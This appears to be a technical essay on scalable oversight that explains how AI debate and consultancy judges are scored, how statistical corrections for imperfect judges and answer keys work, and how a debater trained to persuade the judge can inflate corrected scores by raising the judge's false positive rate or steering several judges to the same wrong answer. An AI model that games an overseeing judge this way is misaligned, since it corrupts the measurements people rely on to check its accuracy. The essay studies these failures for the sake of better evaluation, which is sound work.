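# Scoring AI debate when the debaters are optimized to persuade the judge

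## How AI debates are scored and how imperfect answer keys are corrected for

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems on questions whose answers people cannot easily check. Two AI models, the debaters, argue for different answers. A judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI model, reads the arguments and decides which answer is right. Debate is part of scalable oversight, the study of how a weaker overseer can supervise a stronger system.

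Researchers need an answer key to measure how often debate leads the judge to the right answer. On the hard questions that make debate attractive, the key is often missing or contains mistakes. Doctors have long faced the same problem when assessing the accuracy of a diagnostic test, because they often have no perfect test to compare it with. Epidemiologists and statisticians have developed corrections for this, and AI researchers have begun to borrow them. The corrections assume that whatever is being measured does not influence the test's errors. This assumption seldom causes trouble in medicine, but a debater that has learned to persuade the judge can violate it by influencing the judge's errors.

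### Debate and consultancy

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed the method as a game in which both debaters see a question, each states an answer, and they take turns making short statements. The judge then reads the exchange and decides who wins. The game is zero-sum, so each debater tries to maximize its own chance of winning.

Irving and colleagues give the example of a debate about where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so a judge who stopped there would side with Bob. Alice then points out that the traveler's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that expedited passport service takes only two weeks. The debate continues until neither side can add anything that would change the judge's mind. The judge has to weigh only the line of argument the debaters picked out, not everything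 there is to know about the two places. This depends on a claim that Irving and colleagues call central: "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They add that whether the claim is true in a given setting is an empirical question.

Experimenters usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one model argues for one answer with no opponent. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) tested both on questions about science fiction stories that the judge could not read. The experts could read the story and show the judge short verified quotations from it. In consultancy, the expert had an even chance of being assigned the wrong answer, and the judge could ask questions for as long as seemed useful. With people as the experts, judges were right 84% of the time in debate and 74% in consultancy. With GPT-4 as the experts, the figures were 78% and 80%,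 too close to tell apart.

Later experiments vary the format. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), two copies of GPT-4o argue over three rounds about whether a factual claim is true, while the lone consultant argues for an assigned side and takes questions after the opening round. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) instructs its AI judge to probe whatever it believes is flawed in the consultant's reasoning. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) let the consultant defend its own answer, so no model has to lie on instruction. Their version of debate adds a critic that may agree or disagree with that answer. Consultancy is also of practical interest beyond its role as a baseline because, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out, the overseer at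 deployment is often a person deciding whether to accept a single model's answer.

The judge's accuracy matters beyond ranking these formats because developers may also use its verdicts as rewards in training, where its mistakes shape the model. Elasky and colleagues argue that accepting a wrong answer is worse than rejecting a correct one, because it rewards the model for flawed reasoning, while rejecting a correct answer only withholds a reward the model had earned.

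### Four numbers that describe a judge

A judge can be described in the terms doctors use for a diagnostic test, where a "positive" result means that the judge accepts the answer under test. Sensitivity is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, and specificity is the share of wrong answers that the judge rejects. The false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, or 1 minus specificity. Youden's J is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. It is 0 for a judge who guesses and 1 for a perfect judge.

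| Setting | Sensitivity | Specificity | J | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human consultant (Michael and colleagues) | 0.88 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 74% |
| GPT-4 consultant (Michael and colleagues) | 0.74 | 0.87 | 0.61 | 80% |
| Human debate (Michael and colleagues) | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.68 | 84% |
| Qwen consultancy (Elasky and colleagues) | 0.95 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 80.5% |
| Qwen debate (Elasky and colleagues) | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 87.9% |

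Some of these values are calculated from reported results. Michael and colleagues found that human consultants defending a wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time. With an even split between right and wrong assignments, an overall accuracy of 74% implies a sensitivity of about 0.88. In their debates, the judge chose between one right and one wrong answer, so if the answer under test is picked at random, sensitivity and specificity both equal accuracy. The Qwen rows concern competitive programming problems, with a 122-billion-parameter model arguing and a 35-billion-parameter model judging. Elasky and colleagues report errors as shares of all items, and dividing these by the share of answers that were actually wrong, about 26%, gives error rates.

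The table shows why accuracy alone can mislead. Judges were equally accurate with the GPT-4 and Qwen consultants, but J was 0.61 with GPT-4 and 0.35 with Qwen. With the Qwen consultant, the judge accepted about 60% of wrong answers but still scored 80.5%, because nearly three quarters of the answers were correct. Accepting every answer would have scored 74%. Adding a critic raised accuracy by only 7 percentage points but raised J from 0.35 to 0.62, almost entirely because the judge rejected more wrong answers. Debate helped in only three of the five pairings that Elasky and colleagues tried, including this one.

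### Correcting for an imperfect judge

Suppose a researcher wants to know what share of a model's answers is correct, but there are too many to check by hand. A judge reads them instead and accepts 62%. The judge rejects some correct answers and accepts some wrong ones, so 62% is not the share that is correct. Rogan and Gladen addressed the same problem for disease screening in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978). They showed that the frequency of positive tests is a bad estimate of how common a disease is, and gave a way to correct it.

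The derivation takes two lines. Write θ for the true share of correct answers. The judge accepts correct answers at a rate equal to the sensitivity, and wrong ones at the false positive rate, so that

acceptance rate = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ).

Solving for θ gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

θ = (acceptance rate + specificity − 1) / J.

If the judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8, J is 0.7. An acceptance rate of 0.62 then gives an estimated share of correct answers of (0.62 + 0.8 − 1) / 0.7 = 0.60. To check, the judge accepts 90% of the correct 60%, which is 54% of all answers, and 20% of the wrong 40%, which is another 8%, for a total of 62%.

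The raw rate was only 2 points off here, but the size of the error depends on how often the model is right. The same judge would accept 34% of answers from a model that was right 20% of the time, and 83% from a model that was right 90% of the time. Raw scores therefore overstate the accuracy of weak models and understate that of strong ones, which makes the difference between them look smaller than it is.

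Researchers don't know a judge's sensitivity and specificity in advance, so they estimate them from a calibration set, a collection of items with trusted labels. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to AI judges and gives a confidence interval that includes uncertainty from both the calibration set and the test items. The calibration set can account for most of that uncertainty. In the example above, with 100 correct and 100 wrong calibration items and an unlimited supply of test answers, the paper's variance formula gives a margin of about 7 points on either side of 0.60. Dividing by J magnifies every error in the inputs, and when J is 0 the correction fails because a judge who accepts right and wrong answers equally often provides no information about θ.

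A medical example shows how large the effect can be. In *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, Edwards, Zivich and colleagues use data from a survey in East Africa, where 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive on a rapid HIV test. An outside validation study put the test's sensitivity at 0.941 and its specificity at 0.969. The corrected prevalence is 2.4%, less than half the raw figure, because even a 3% false positive rate produces a large share of the positives when few people have the disease. But the validation study included only 32 people without HIV, and the standard error of the corrected figure is 3.7 percentage points, larger than the estimate.

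Lee and colleagues tested the method on Chatbot Arena, a benchmark where users vote for the better of two models' responses. They treated the human votes as the truth, used GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, and set aside a random tenth of the votes for calibration. The correction reduced the bias in the estimated win rates of all six models they examined, and the 95% intervals contained the true value 95 to 99% of the time. This is good evidence that the arithmetic works when its conditions hold, which the random split ensured by drawing calibration and test items from the same pool of responses.

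Judges must also be accurate to save any labor. Lee and colleagues derive a condition for this in large samples, and when sensitivity and specificity are equal, it can hold only if both are above about 0.85. Below that, a researcher gets a more precise answer by using the human labels directly on the test items. None of the seven AI judges they assessed on Chatbot Arena met the condition, and the human debates in the table, at 0.84, are just below the threshold.

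### Correcting for an imperfect answer key

The Rogan–Gladen estimator uses the judge's known error rates to score the answers. Researchers who study debate often want to score the judge instead. They compare the judge's verdicts with a reference standard, the labels used as the answer key, which may itself contain errors. Expert labels are the usual example.

Ignoring those errors biases the results. Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, simulated a reference test that detects about 65% of infections, then analyzed the data as if it detected them all. The specificity of the other tests came out at least 10% too low, because when a new test found an infection that the reference had missed, the analysis counted the correct result as a false alarm. Similarly, a debate judge loses points for a correct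 answer when the experts' answer is wrong.

In the simplest case there are two possible answers, the reference is wrong with probability *e* whichever answer is true, and its errors have nothing to do with the judge's. Call the judge's true accuracy *A*. The judge agrees with the reference when both are right or when both are wrong, so the measured agreement is

*m* = *A*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *A*)*e*,

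which rearranges to

*A* = (*m* − *e*) / (1 − 2*e*).

If experts are wrong on 10% of items and the judge agrees with them on 66%, the judge's accuracy is (0.66 − 0.10) / 0.80 = 0.70. A perfect judge would agree with these experts on only 90% of items.

In the debates about science fiction stories, Michael and colleagues asked the debaters to rate how correct the official answer was, and estimated from the ratings that a judge could reach at most about 92.5% accuracy. With *e* = 0.075, the formula corrects the measured 84% to (0.84 − 0.075) / 0.85 = 0.90. That correction is probably too large, because the experimenters had told the judges to pick the answer that the question's author had marked as correct, even if it was mistaken. A judge who follows that instruction well will tend to make the same mistakes about the story as the key.

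### Scoring without an answer key

Latent class models do not need a trusted key. They treat the true answer as unobserved ("latent") and estimate each rater's accuracy from the pattern of agreement among several raters. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) presents the classic form of the method, for medical records in which the patient's true state is not available. One of its examples uses five anaesthetists' ratings of the same patients' fitness for surgery.

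Agreement alone can reveal accuracy, because raters who work separately have no reason to agree beyond chance except that they are all responding to the same truth. Those who track it closely therefore agree more often. For example, consider three judges, A, B and C, each as accurate on correct answers as on wrong ones. A and B agree on 74% of items, A and C on 66%, and B and C on 62%. A judge's margin over guessing is twice the judge's accuracy, minus 1. If the judges' errors are independent, then twice the agreement of any pair, minus 1, equals the product of their two margins. The three products are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying the two that involve A and dividing by the one that does not gives 0.64, the square of A's margin, so A's margin is 0.8 and A's accuracy is 90%. The same method gives an accuracy of 80% for B and 70% for C.

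Correcting for an imperfect answer key uses the same calculation, except that one accuracy is already known. A and C are the experts and the judge from the earlier example, who agree 66% of the time. The square root could also be negative, which would mean that all three judges do worse than guessing. The data fit that possibility equally well, so the analyst has to assume it is false.

Real raters usually have different error rates on positives and negatives, which adds unknowns. Walter and Irwig (1988), in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*, compare the number of unknowns with the number of independent facts in the data. With two raters there are five unknowns, two error rates for each rater plus the prevalence, but the cross-table of their verdicts supplies only three independent frequencies. With three raters there are seven unknowns and seven independent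 frequencies, so three is the smallest number that works without further assumptions. Hui and Walter showed in 1980 that two tests can suffice if they are used in two populations with different disease rates and their error rates are the same in both. Dawid and Skene fitted their model by guessing each patient's true state, estimating every rater's error rates from that guess, using those rates to improve the guess, and repeating until the estimates stopped changing.

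Walter and Irwig analyze chest X-rays of 1,692 men employed in asbestos mines and mills, which three experienced readers had examined for thickening of the lung lining. If the majority opinion is taken as the truth, the readers missed 15%, 25% and 16% of cases. The latent class model estimates that they missed 24%, 36% and 25%, because it allows for cases that most of the readers overlooked. The second reader looks the least accurate by either calculation, but Walter and Irwig note that the data could also be explained by the other two readers sharing some of their mistakes.

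These models can show that a reference standard is inaccurate. *Application of Bayesian modeling for diagnostic assays of Mycobacterium avium subsp. paratuberculosis* (Hemati, Meletis and colleagues, 2022) evaluated four tests for a chronic gut infection in 73 sheep and 54 goats. Veterinarians regard fecal culture as the gold standard for live animals, but the model estimated that it detects only 29% of infected sheep and 27% of infected goats.

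### What the corrections take for granted

All three methods require constant error rates. The Rogan–Gladen estimator requires the judge's sensitivity and specificity to be the same on the calibration set and on the answers under test. Lee and colleagues justify this assumption by noting that the same judge and prompt are commonly used on both sets. Comparing several models requires a stronger assumption, called judge invariance, that the judge's error rates are the same whichever model produced the answer or argument. The correction for an imperfect key likewise requires a single value of *e*, and a basic latent class model gives each rater one sensitivity and one specificity. Medical tests do not always meet this requirement. Walter and Irwig mention that the error rates of breast cancer screening may depend on age because breast tissue changes, in which case analysts can estimate the rates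 separately for each age group.

The correction for an imperfect key and the basic latent class model also need conditional independence, meaning that raters' errors are unrelated once the true answer is fixed. The Rogan–Gladen estimator avoids this requirement only if the calibration labels are correct. Independence fails even among laboratory tests, because severe infections are easier for every test to detect, and it is hard to identify which tests have linked errors. Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024), in *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, simulated four tests, two of them with linked errors, and the standard checks identified the right pair only 10 to 12% of the time. Debate judges' errors can be linked too, because the same persuasive argument can mislead several of them.

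Finally, the errors must not respond to what the researcher is scoring. This is usually a safe assumption for a blood test. A rapid HIV test reacts to substances in the sample, and neither the virus nor the patient can learn where the test is weak and adjust the sample accordingly. Walter and Irwig do list deliberate misstatement among the sources of error in medical data, but in the models they review, it occurs at a fixed rate, as clerical errors do.

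In the experiments of Michael and colleagues, a debater's score was the logarithm of the judge's final probability for that debater's answer. The score did not depend on which answer was correct, so debaters defending the wrong answer could raise their score only by making the judge more likely to err.

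## What happens to a corrected score when the debater changes the judge's error rates

Trusted labels are expensive, so a researcher may collect one calibration set with the current debaters and keep using it for new ones. If a new debater is better at persuading the judge to accept wrong answers, the judge's actual false positive rate is higher than the one used in the correction. The corrected score is then wrong, and a short calculation gives the exact error.

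### The bias formula

J equals the sensitivity minus the false positive rate. Suppose the researcher measured both rates on an old debater and now scores a new one, for which the judge's rates are different. With θ again the true share of correct answers, the judge accepts the new debater's answers at the rate

acceptance rate = new sensitivity × θ + new false positive rate × (1 − θ).

The researcher does not know the new rates and puts the old ones into the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

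corrected score = (acceptance rate − old false positive rate) / J.

If the rates had not changed, this would equal θ. A change in the rates shifts the acceptance rate, and the corrected score shifts by the same amount divided by J:

bias = [θ × (change in sensitivity) + (1 − θ) × (change in false positive rate)] / J.

Here, J is the old value, from the calibration set. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) derives this result for AI judges. *Decision-theoretic recruitment and validation planning for depression surveys* (Liu, 2026) gives the same expression for a questionnaire that is less accurate in a new population than in the one where it was validated.

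The change in sensitivity affects only correct answers, so its effect on the score is proportional to θ. The change in the false positive rate affects only wrong answers, so its effect is proportional to 1 − θ. Getting the judge to accept more wrong answers therefore raises the score a lot for a debater that is usually wrong but only a little for one that is nearly always right.

Dividing by J magnifies changes in the acceptance rate because the judge's errors make that rate change less than true accuracy does. With a J of 0.7, a rise of 10 points in the true share of correct answers raises the acceptance rate by only 7 points, so the estimator converts every 7 points of acceptance into 10 points of accuracy. It makes the same conversion when the 7 points came from persuasion. With a J of 0.1, one extra point of acceptance becomes 10 points of apparent accuracy.

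### An example in both directions

This example uses the judge from the earlier example, which has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 0.2 on the calibration set, and a debater that is right 60% of the time. Only the judge's false positive rate changes.

| Case | False positive rate | Acceptance rate | Corrected score | True share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in calibration | 0.2 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
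| Debater has become more persuasive | 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| An opponent exposes more errors | 0.1 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.60 |

Persuasion adds 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 to the acceptance rate, and dividing by 0.7 turns this into a bias of 0.17. The raw acceptance rate is 14 points too high and the corrected score is 17 points too high, so the correction increases the error. With an effective opponent, the judge rejects more wrong answers, so the acceptance rate falls and the correction subtracts for false positives that no longer happen. This makes the corrected score 6 points too low, even though the judge has become more accurate. Optimization can therefore bias the score in either direction, depending on whether it helps or misleads the judge.

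Persuasion distorts the corrected score much more when the judge is weaker. Suppose the calibration set gives a sensitivity of 0.7 and a false positive rate of 0.4, so that J is 0.3, and persuasion again raises the false positive rate by 0.3. The judge now accepts 70% of correct answers and 70% of wrong ones, so its verdicts carry no information about which answers are correct. The corrected score is (0.70 − 0.40) / 0.3, or 100%.

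Persuasion can also rank a less accurate debater above a more accurate one. With the original judge, a debater that is right half the time but raises the judge's false positive rate to 0.5 gets a corrected score of 0.71, while a debater that is right 60% of the time and leaves the judge's error rates unchanged gets 0.60.

Changes of this size occur in practice. In the programming experiment by Elasky and colleagues, adding a critic to the Qwen consultant raised the judge's specificity from 0.39 to 0.67 and left its sensitivity at 0.95. About 74% of the answers were correct. Correcting the debate scores with error rates measured in consultancy would give about 53%, and correcting the consultancy scores with error rates measured in debate would give about 86%. The first error is larger because the correction divides by J, which was little more than half as large in consultancy as in debate.

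The acceptance rate alone does not reveal the problem, because the judge in the first example would also accept 74% of answers from an unpersuasive model that was right 77% of the time. Edwards and colleagues note that a corrected score below 0 or above 1 can be a sign that the validation data do not carry over to the population under study, but this check catches only extreme cases. For the debater that is right 60% of the time, the judge would have to accept more than 90% of wrong answers before the corrected score exceeded 100%.

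Confidence intervals do not help either, because they account for chance variation in the calibration set but not for a later change in the judge's error rates. With 100 correct and 100 wrong calibration items, the interval around 0.77 runs from about 0.70 to 0.84. Ten times as many items would narrow it to about 0.75 to 0.79, but it would still be centered on the wrong value. Liu simulated the same problem for a depression survey with more than 43,000 invitations and a true prevalence of 2.7%. When the questionnaire's specificity fell from 0.86 to 0.80 and the analysis kept the old figure, the corrected prevalence was about 8 points too high. All 10,000 simulated intervals met the survey's target for precision, and none contained the true value.

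### When a calibration set can be reused

Lee and colleagues argue for reusing the same calibration set when the share of correct answers varies between batches of test data, as it often does. They show that the Rogan–Gladen estimator remains valid when that share changes if the judge's verdicts depend only on whether an answer is correct, because sensitivity and specificity then stay the same.

Some other methods lack this property. Prediction-powered inference is a family of methods that combines a few trusted labels with many machine verdicts. In its simplest form, it adds the average gap between label and verdict in the calibration set to the raw acceptance rate. Suppose 30% of the calibration answers are correct. The judge from the first example accepts 41% of them, so the gap is −11 points. If 60% of the test answers are correct, the judge accepts 62%, and the method estimates 51%,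 while the Rogan–Gladen estimator gives the correct 60%.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that prediction-powered inference has smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen estimator in large samples when the calibration items are a random part of the sample being scored. The Rogan–Gladen estimator is attractive mainly when the calibration items were not sampled this way.

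In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) tested the claim about shifts on 9,999 pairs of responses from Chatbot Arena. They varied the share of positive labels in the calibration set and kept the test set at its natural 51%. The bias of the Rogan–Gladen estimator averaged less than 0.007. The competing method they proposed, which converts the judge's numerical score into an expected trusted score, was 0.14 too low when the calibration share was 30% and 0.14 too high when it was 70%. When the shares matched, their method was more accurate, with a typical error of 0.009 against 0.032 for Rogan–Gladen.

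These results settle the question about the mix of right and wrong answers, but they do not show that verdicts depend only on correctness, which Lee and colleagues assume. They acknowledge that length, style or type of prompt may affect the judge differently in the two datasets, and suggest estimating error rates separately for groups such as short and long responses. That works for a feature the researcher has thought of and can measure, but the researcher may not have thought of a debater's persuasive technique or be able to measure it.

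Landesberg and Narayan point out that a judge's scores can change meaning even when the questions stay the same, if a new model answers in a manner that the judge is biased for or against. They calibrated a judge on answers from one Llama model and tested the calibration on four other configurations. It held for a rerun of the same model, a different system prompt and a larger Llama model. It failed for a model set up to give poor and confusing answers, whose quality the judge overstated by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. That model still ranked last, so the error would not have mattered to a researcher who wanted only a ranking. The model resembles a debater arguing for a wrong answer more than the other three configurations do, but it had no incentive to win the judge's approval.

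### When verdicts depend on the model

Other evidence suggests that judge invariance often fails to some degree without anyone trying to break it. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) planted false claims in the material given to three models, then tested three AI judges on the models' answers. It reports that a Grok judge caught 78% of errors in GPT's answers and 86% in Gemini's. The models' habits seem to explain part of such differences. Most of the judges' false alarms concerned answers in which a model pointed out a conflict in the material or declined to commit, and some models give more of these answers than others.

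A model can also get credit for wrong answers if it shares the judge's mistakes and the judge marks answers correct when they match its own (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*). The judges in that study overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same company. They understated the accuracy of stronger models, because a judge marks a right answer wrong when its own answer is wrong.

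Even the choice of questions can make a corrected score wrong. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026), using error rates measured on a full benchmark led to overcorrection on subsets of easier items, and more data would not have fixed this.

Fiedler's paper works out what such differences do to a comparison between two models. If both share one set of error rates, the false positive rate cancels when one corrected score is subtracted from the other, leaving

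estimated difference = (difference in acceptance rates) / J.

Any difference in how the judge treats the two models therefore enters the comparison magnified by 1/J. Fiedler also shows that changing the estimator does not avoid this problem. A refined form of prediction-powered inference gives the judge's verdicts an adjustable weight. When there are trusted labels for the model being scored, the best weight shrinks toward zero as J does, so the estimate comes to depend only on the labels if the judge is useless. But when the labels come from another model, avoiding bias requires a weight of exactly 1/J, even if the judge treats both models alike. With that weight, the method becomes the Rogan–Gladen estimator.

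Fiedler's simulations compare two models whose true accuracies differ by 5 points. In one series, J differs between the models by 0.05 and the judge's overall quality varies. The intervals from shared calibration contain the true difference less often than they should even when J is moderate, and the results worsen as J falls. In the other, J is 0.3 for one model and the difference in J between the models grows from zero. By the time that difference reaches 0.3, the corrected comparison is more biased than the raw one, and its intervals contain the true accuracy difference less often.

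These simulations set sensitivity equal to specificity, so the judge has a higher sensitivity and a lower false positive rate on a model that is easier to judge, and the two terms of the bias formula partly cancel. A persuasive debater may make the judge accept both right and wrong answers more often, in which case the terms add up, making the bias larger.

### Corrected comparisons on real exam questions

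Fiedler then tested the correction on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of difficult multiple-choice questions in many subjects. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered the questions. An AI judge read each model's reasoning, with the final answer letter removed, and decided whether it led to the correct answer. The benchmark's answer key determined which answers were correct. Fiedler measured the judge's error rates on Qwen's answers to a third of the questions, then used them to correct both models' scores on the rest. This simulates the situation of a developer who has labels for an existing model but not for a new one. The table gives Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's, with Mistral Large as the judge.

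| Subject | J for Gemma | J for Qwen | True difference | Raw difference | Corrected difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math | 0.397 | 0.516 | +0.003 | −0.046 | −0.089 (−0.156 to −0.030) |
| Biology | 0.094 | 0.382 | +0.048 | −0.127 | −0.330 (−0.493 to −0.194) |
| Law | 0.142 | 0.184 | +0.026 | +0.025 | +0.126 (−0.071 to +0.374) |
| Engineering | 0.342 | 0.446 | +0.012 | +0.093 | +0.208 (+0.122 to +0.319) |

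In all four subjects, the corrected difference is further from the truth than the raw one. The same is true with Fiedler's other judge, Gemma 4 31B. The raw differences are not reliable either. The raw difference for law is accurate by luck, because the judge accepted about 70% of each model's answers when only about a third were correct, and the two overestimates canceled.

Biology is the most serious case. Gemma was the better model by 4.8 points, but the corrected comparison put it 33 points behind, with an interval entirely below zero. The bias formula explains most of this error. The judge accepted 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers but only 74.6% of Gemma's. Gemma was right 76.6% of the time, so the lower sensitivity alone reduces its corrected score by 0.766 × 0.242 / 0.38, or about 48 points. The judge's slightly higher false positive rate for Gemma raises the score by about 3 points.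 The formula therefore predicts an error of about 45 points. The actual error was 52, and sampling error in the calibration set can account for the rest. Fiedler remarks on the judge's low specificity for Gemma (0.348), but it was almost as low for Qwen (0.395), and the difference in sensitivity caused most of the error. Measuring error rates separately for each model removed the confident wrong answer but left an interval from −0.635 to +0.528.

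The engineering results look more like persuasion. The judge accepted 20% of Qwen's wrong answers and 36% of Gemma's, and it also accepted a slightly higher share of Gemma's correct answers. Gemma was right 39% of the time, but its raw score was 48% and its corrected score was 61%.

Fiedler recommends checking J for each model, and the difference in J between them, before trusting a corrected comparison. In biology this check clearly flags a problem, since J for Gemma is close to zero and the interval for the difference is far from zero. In engineering the interval for the difference in J includes zero. The judge accepted both right and wrong answers more often from Gemma, but J measures only the gap between the two acceptance rates, so it does not change when both rise equally. If a debater raised the sensitivity in the first example from 0.9 to 1 and the false positive rate from 0.2 to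 0.3, J would stay at 0.7, but the corrected score would rise from 0.60 to 0.74. Fiedler calls a small difference in J necessary but not sufficient, and also asks researchers to report sensitivity and specificity separately. This second check is more useful for engineering, because the interval for the difference in specificity excludes zero.

Gemma and Qwen were answering exam questions in this experiment, and nobody had optimized either model against the judge, Mistral Large. The differences in error rates were incidental effects of how each model writes and where it makes mistakes. They had no consistent direction, and they lowered Gemma's corrected score in biology but raised it in engineering.

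If the debater were trained against the judge, these changes in error rates would no longer be accidental. A consultant rewarded for acceptance gains from any argument that raises the judge's false positive rate, and a correction based on calibration data collected before training will count that gain as accuracy. A developer who then picks the version with the highest corrected score will tend to pick one that has changed the judge's error rates the most. In debate, the opponent is also trained, and it lowers the false positive rate when it exposes errors. Whether the corrected score is too high or too low then depends on which side's training has changed the judge's verdicts more, which can't be determined from the acceptance rate.

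## How agreement on the same wrong answer passes for accuracy

Without trusted labels for a new debater, a researcher cannot remeasure the judge's error rates, but can show the same debates to several judges and see how often they agree. Latent class models estimate each judge's accuracy from that agreement, assuming that only the truth makes judges agree beyond chance. A persuasive debater can violate this assumption by convincing several judges of the same wrong answer, which can raise their estimated accuracy.

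With two possible answers, two judges disagree only when exactly one of them is wrong, so

agreement = 1 − first judge's error rate − second judge's error rate + 2 × share of items both get wrong.

*The logic of NTQR evaluations of noisy AI agents* (2023) discusses an earlier attempt to estimate accuracy from equations of this kind. Three judges supply three agreement rates, which give three equations for their three error rates. Each equation also contains the share of items that both judges get wrong. If the errors are independent, that share is the product of the two error rates and adds no unknown. Otherwise, the correlation is a separate unknown, as *Streaming algorithms for evaluating noisy judges on unlabeled data* (2023) points out. The equation adds this share to the agreement rate, so mistakes that two judges have in common raise their agreement.

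### Three judges and one misleading argument

Suppose three judges read the same debates, and each of the two possible answers is correct half the time. On 80% of items, each judge is right 85% of the time, independently of the others. On the other 20%, the debater steers all three to the wrong answer. Each judge's true accuracy is therefore 0.8 × 0.85 = 68%.

On an ordinary item, two judges agree if both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability 0.85² + 0.15² = 0.745. On a steered item they always agree. Overall, any two judges agree on

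0.8 × 0.745 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.796

of items. A latent class model with one accuracy *p* per judge assumes that all agreement comes from independent judgments, so that

*p*² + (1 − *p*)² = 0.796.

This is the same as (2*p* − 1)² = 2 × 0.796 − 1 = 0.592. Taking the square root gives 2*p* − 1 = 0.769, so *p* is 88%. The estimate is 20 points above the judges' true accuracy and higher than the 85% they achieve when nobody steers them.

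| Share of items steered | Pairwise agreement | Estimated accuracy | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.745 | 85% | 85% |
| 10% | 0.771 | 87% | 77% |
| 20% | 0.796 | 88% | 68% |
| 30% | 0.822 | 90% | 60% |
| 40% | 0.847 | 92% | 51% |

The estimate rises as true accuracy falls, because two judges always agree on a steered item but would otherwise have agreed on it only 74.5% of the time. A developer who used this estimate to choose among debaters would prefer the one that misled the judges most often.

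Collecting more items would not help. In the 20% case, all three judges agree on 69.4% of items, and each judge is the lone dissenter on 10.2%. Three independent judges with an accuracy of 88.47% would produce exactly these frequencies, so a model that assumes independence fits perfectly and no test of fit can reveal the problem.

The error is largest when the judges are unanimous, which is also when they look most reliable. Under the model, a unanimous verdict is right 99.8% of the time. In fact, only 71% of unanimous verdicts are right, and 29% come from steered items.

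Suppose we add a fourth judge whom the debater cannot steer and who has an 85% chance of being right on each item. This judge agrees with each of the others on 0.8 × 0.745 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 62.6% of items. The model still estimates the three steered judges' accuracy at 88%, but it estimates the fourth's at only 66%. It ranks the most accurate judge last because that judge often disagrees with the others when they share a mistake.

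*Independence Tests Without Ground Truth for Noisy Learners* (2020) proposes a check that seems suited to this situation. It solves for accuracy separately in each trio of four classifiers and compares the results. In the paper's experiments, the trios gave consistent results when the classifiers' errors were nearly uncorrelated and conflicting results when the correlation was large. Here, every trio gives the same accuracies, 88% for a steered judge and 66% for the unsteered one, even though the steered judges' errors are strongly correlated.

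### Agreement measures what the judges share

Medical statisticians have long known that latent class models can overestimate accuracy. In *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance*, Pepe and Janes (2007) derived explicit formulas for the three-test case, showing how the estimates depend on the associations between test results. They conclude that the estimates "clearly have no basis" when conditional independence fails.

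A latent class model sorts items into two hidden groups that account for the raters' agreement, and the analyst treats those groups as the true answers. *When Do Latent Class Models Overstate Accuracy for Binary Classifiers?* (Spencer, 2008) explains that if the groups differ from the truth, error rates measured against them tend to be too low, because fitting the model in effect selects the groups that make the raters look most accurate. Spencer illustrates this with three hearing tests given to 666 people whose true condition was known from a gold standard. The tests' real false positive rates were 40%, 36% and 54%, but the model estimated them at 13%, 13% and 31%. It also underestimated how many impaired people each test missed.

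Criminal trials are closer to debate, because the judge and jury hear the same lawyers present the same evidence. Spencer discusses an analysis that compared judges' and juries' verdicts in 411 burglary and auto theft trials from the 1950s, assuming that the two made errors independently. It estimated that judges would never convict an innocent defendant and would acquit only 1.2% of guilty ones. The first estimate had a standard error of 40 percentage points, so it was nearly worthless even if the errors were independent. Spencer doubts that they were, because cases differ in the strength of the evidence.

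Spencer had also analyzed 271 trials from 2000 and 2001 with a model that included the judge's and the jury's ratings of the evidence. He estimated that judges would have convicted 37% of innocent defendants and that juries did convict 25%. The samples differ and the earlier figure is very imprecise, so the contrast does not isolate the effect of the assumption. But it does show that agreement between two audiences of the same argument can be weak evidence that they are right.

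### An answer key that is wrong in the same places

The correction for an imperfect answer key can fail in the same way if the judge and the experts who made the key tend to be wrong on the same items. In the earlier example, the experts are wrong on 10% of items and the judge on 30%. If their errors are independent, they coincide on 3% of items. The judge then agrees with the key on 66% of items, and the correction returns the judge's true accuracy of 70%.

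Now suppose the debater persuades the judge of the wrong answer on every item the experts also get wrong, while the judge's total error rate stays at 30%. Both are then wrong on 10% of items, and agreement rises to 80%. The corrected accuracy is (0.80 − 0.1) / 0.8 = 87.5%.

| Items both get wrong | Agreement with experts | Corrected accuracy | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 62.5% | 70% |
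| 3% (independent errors) | 66% | 70% | 70% |
| 10% (fully matched errors) | 80% | 87.5% | 70% |

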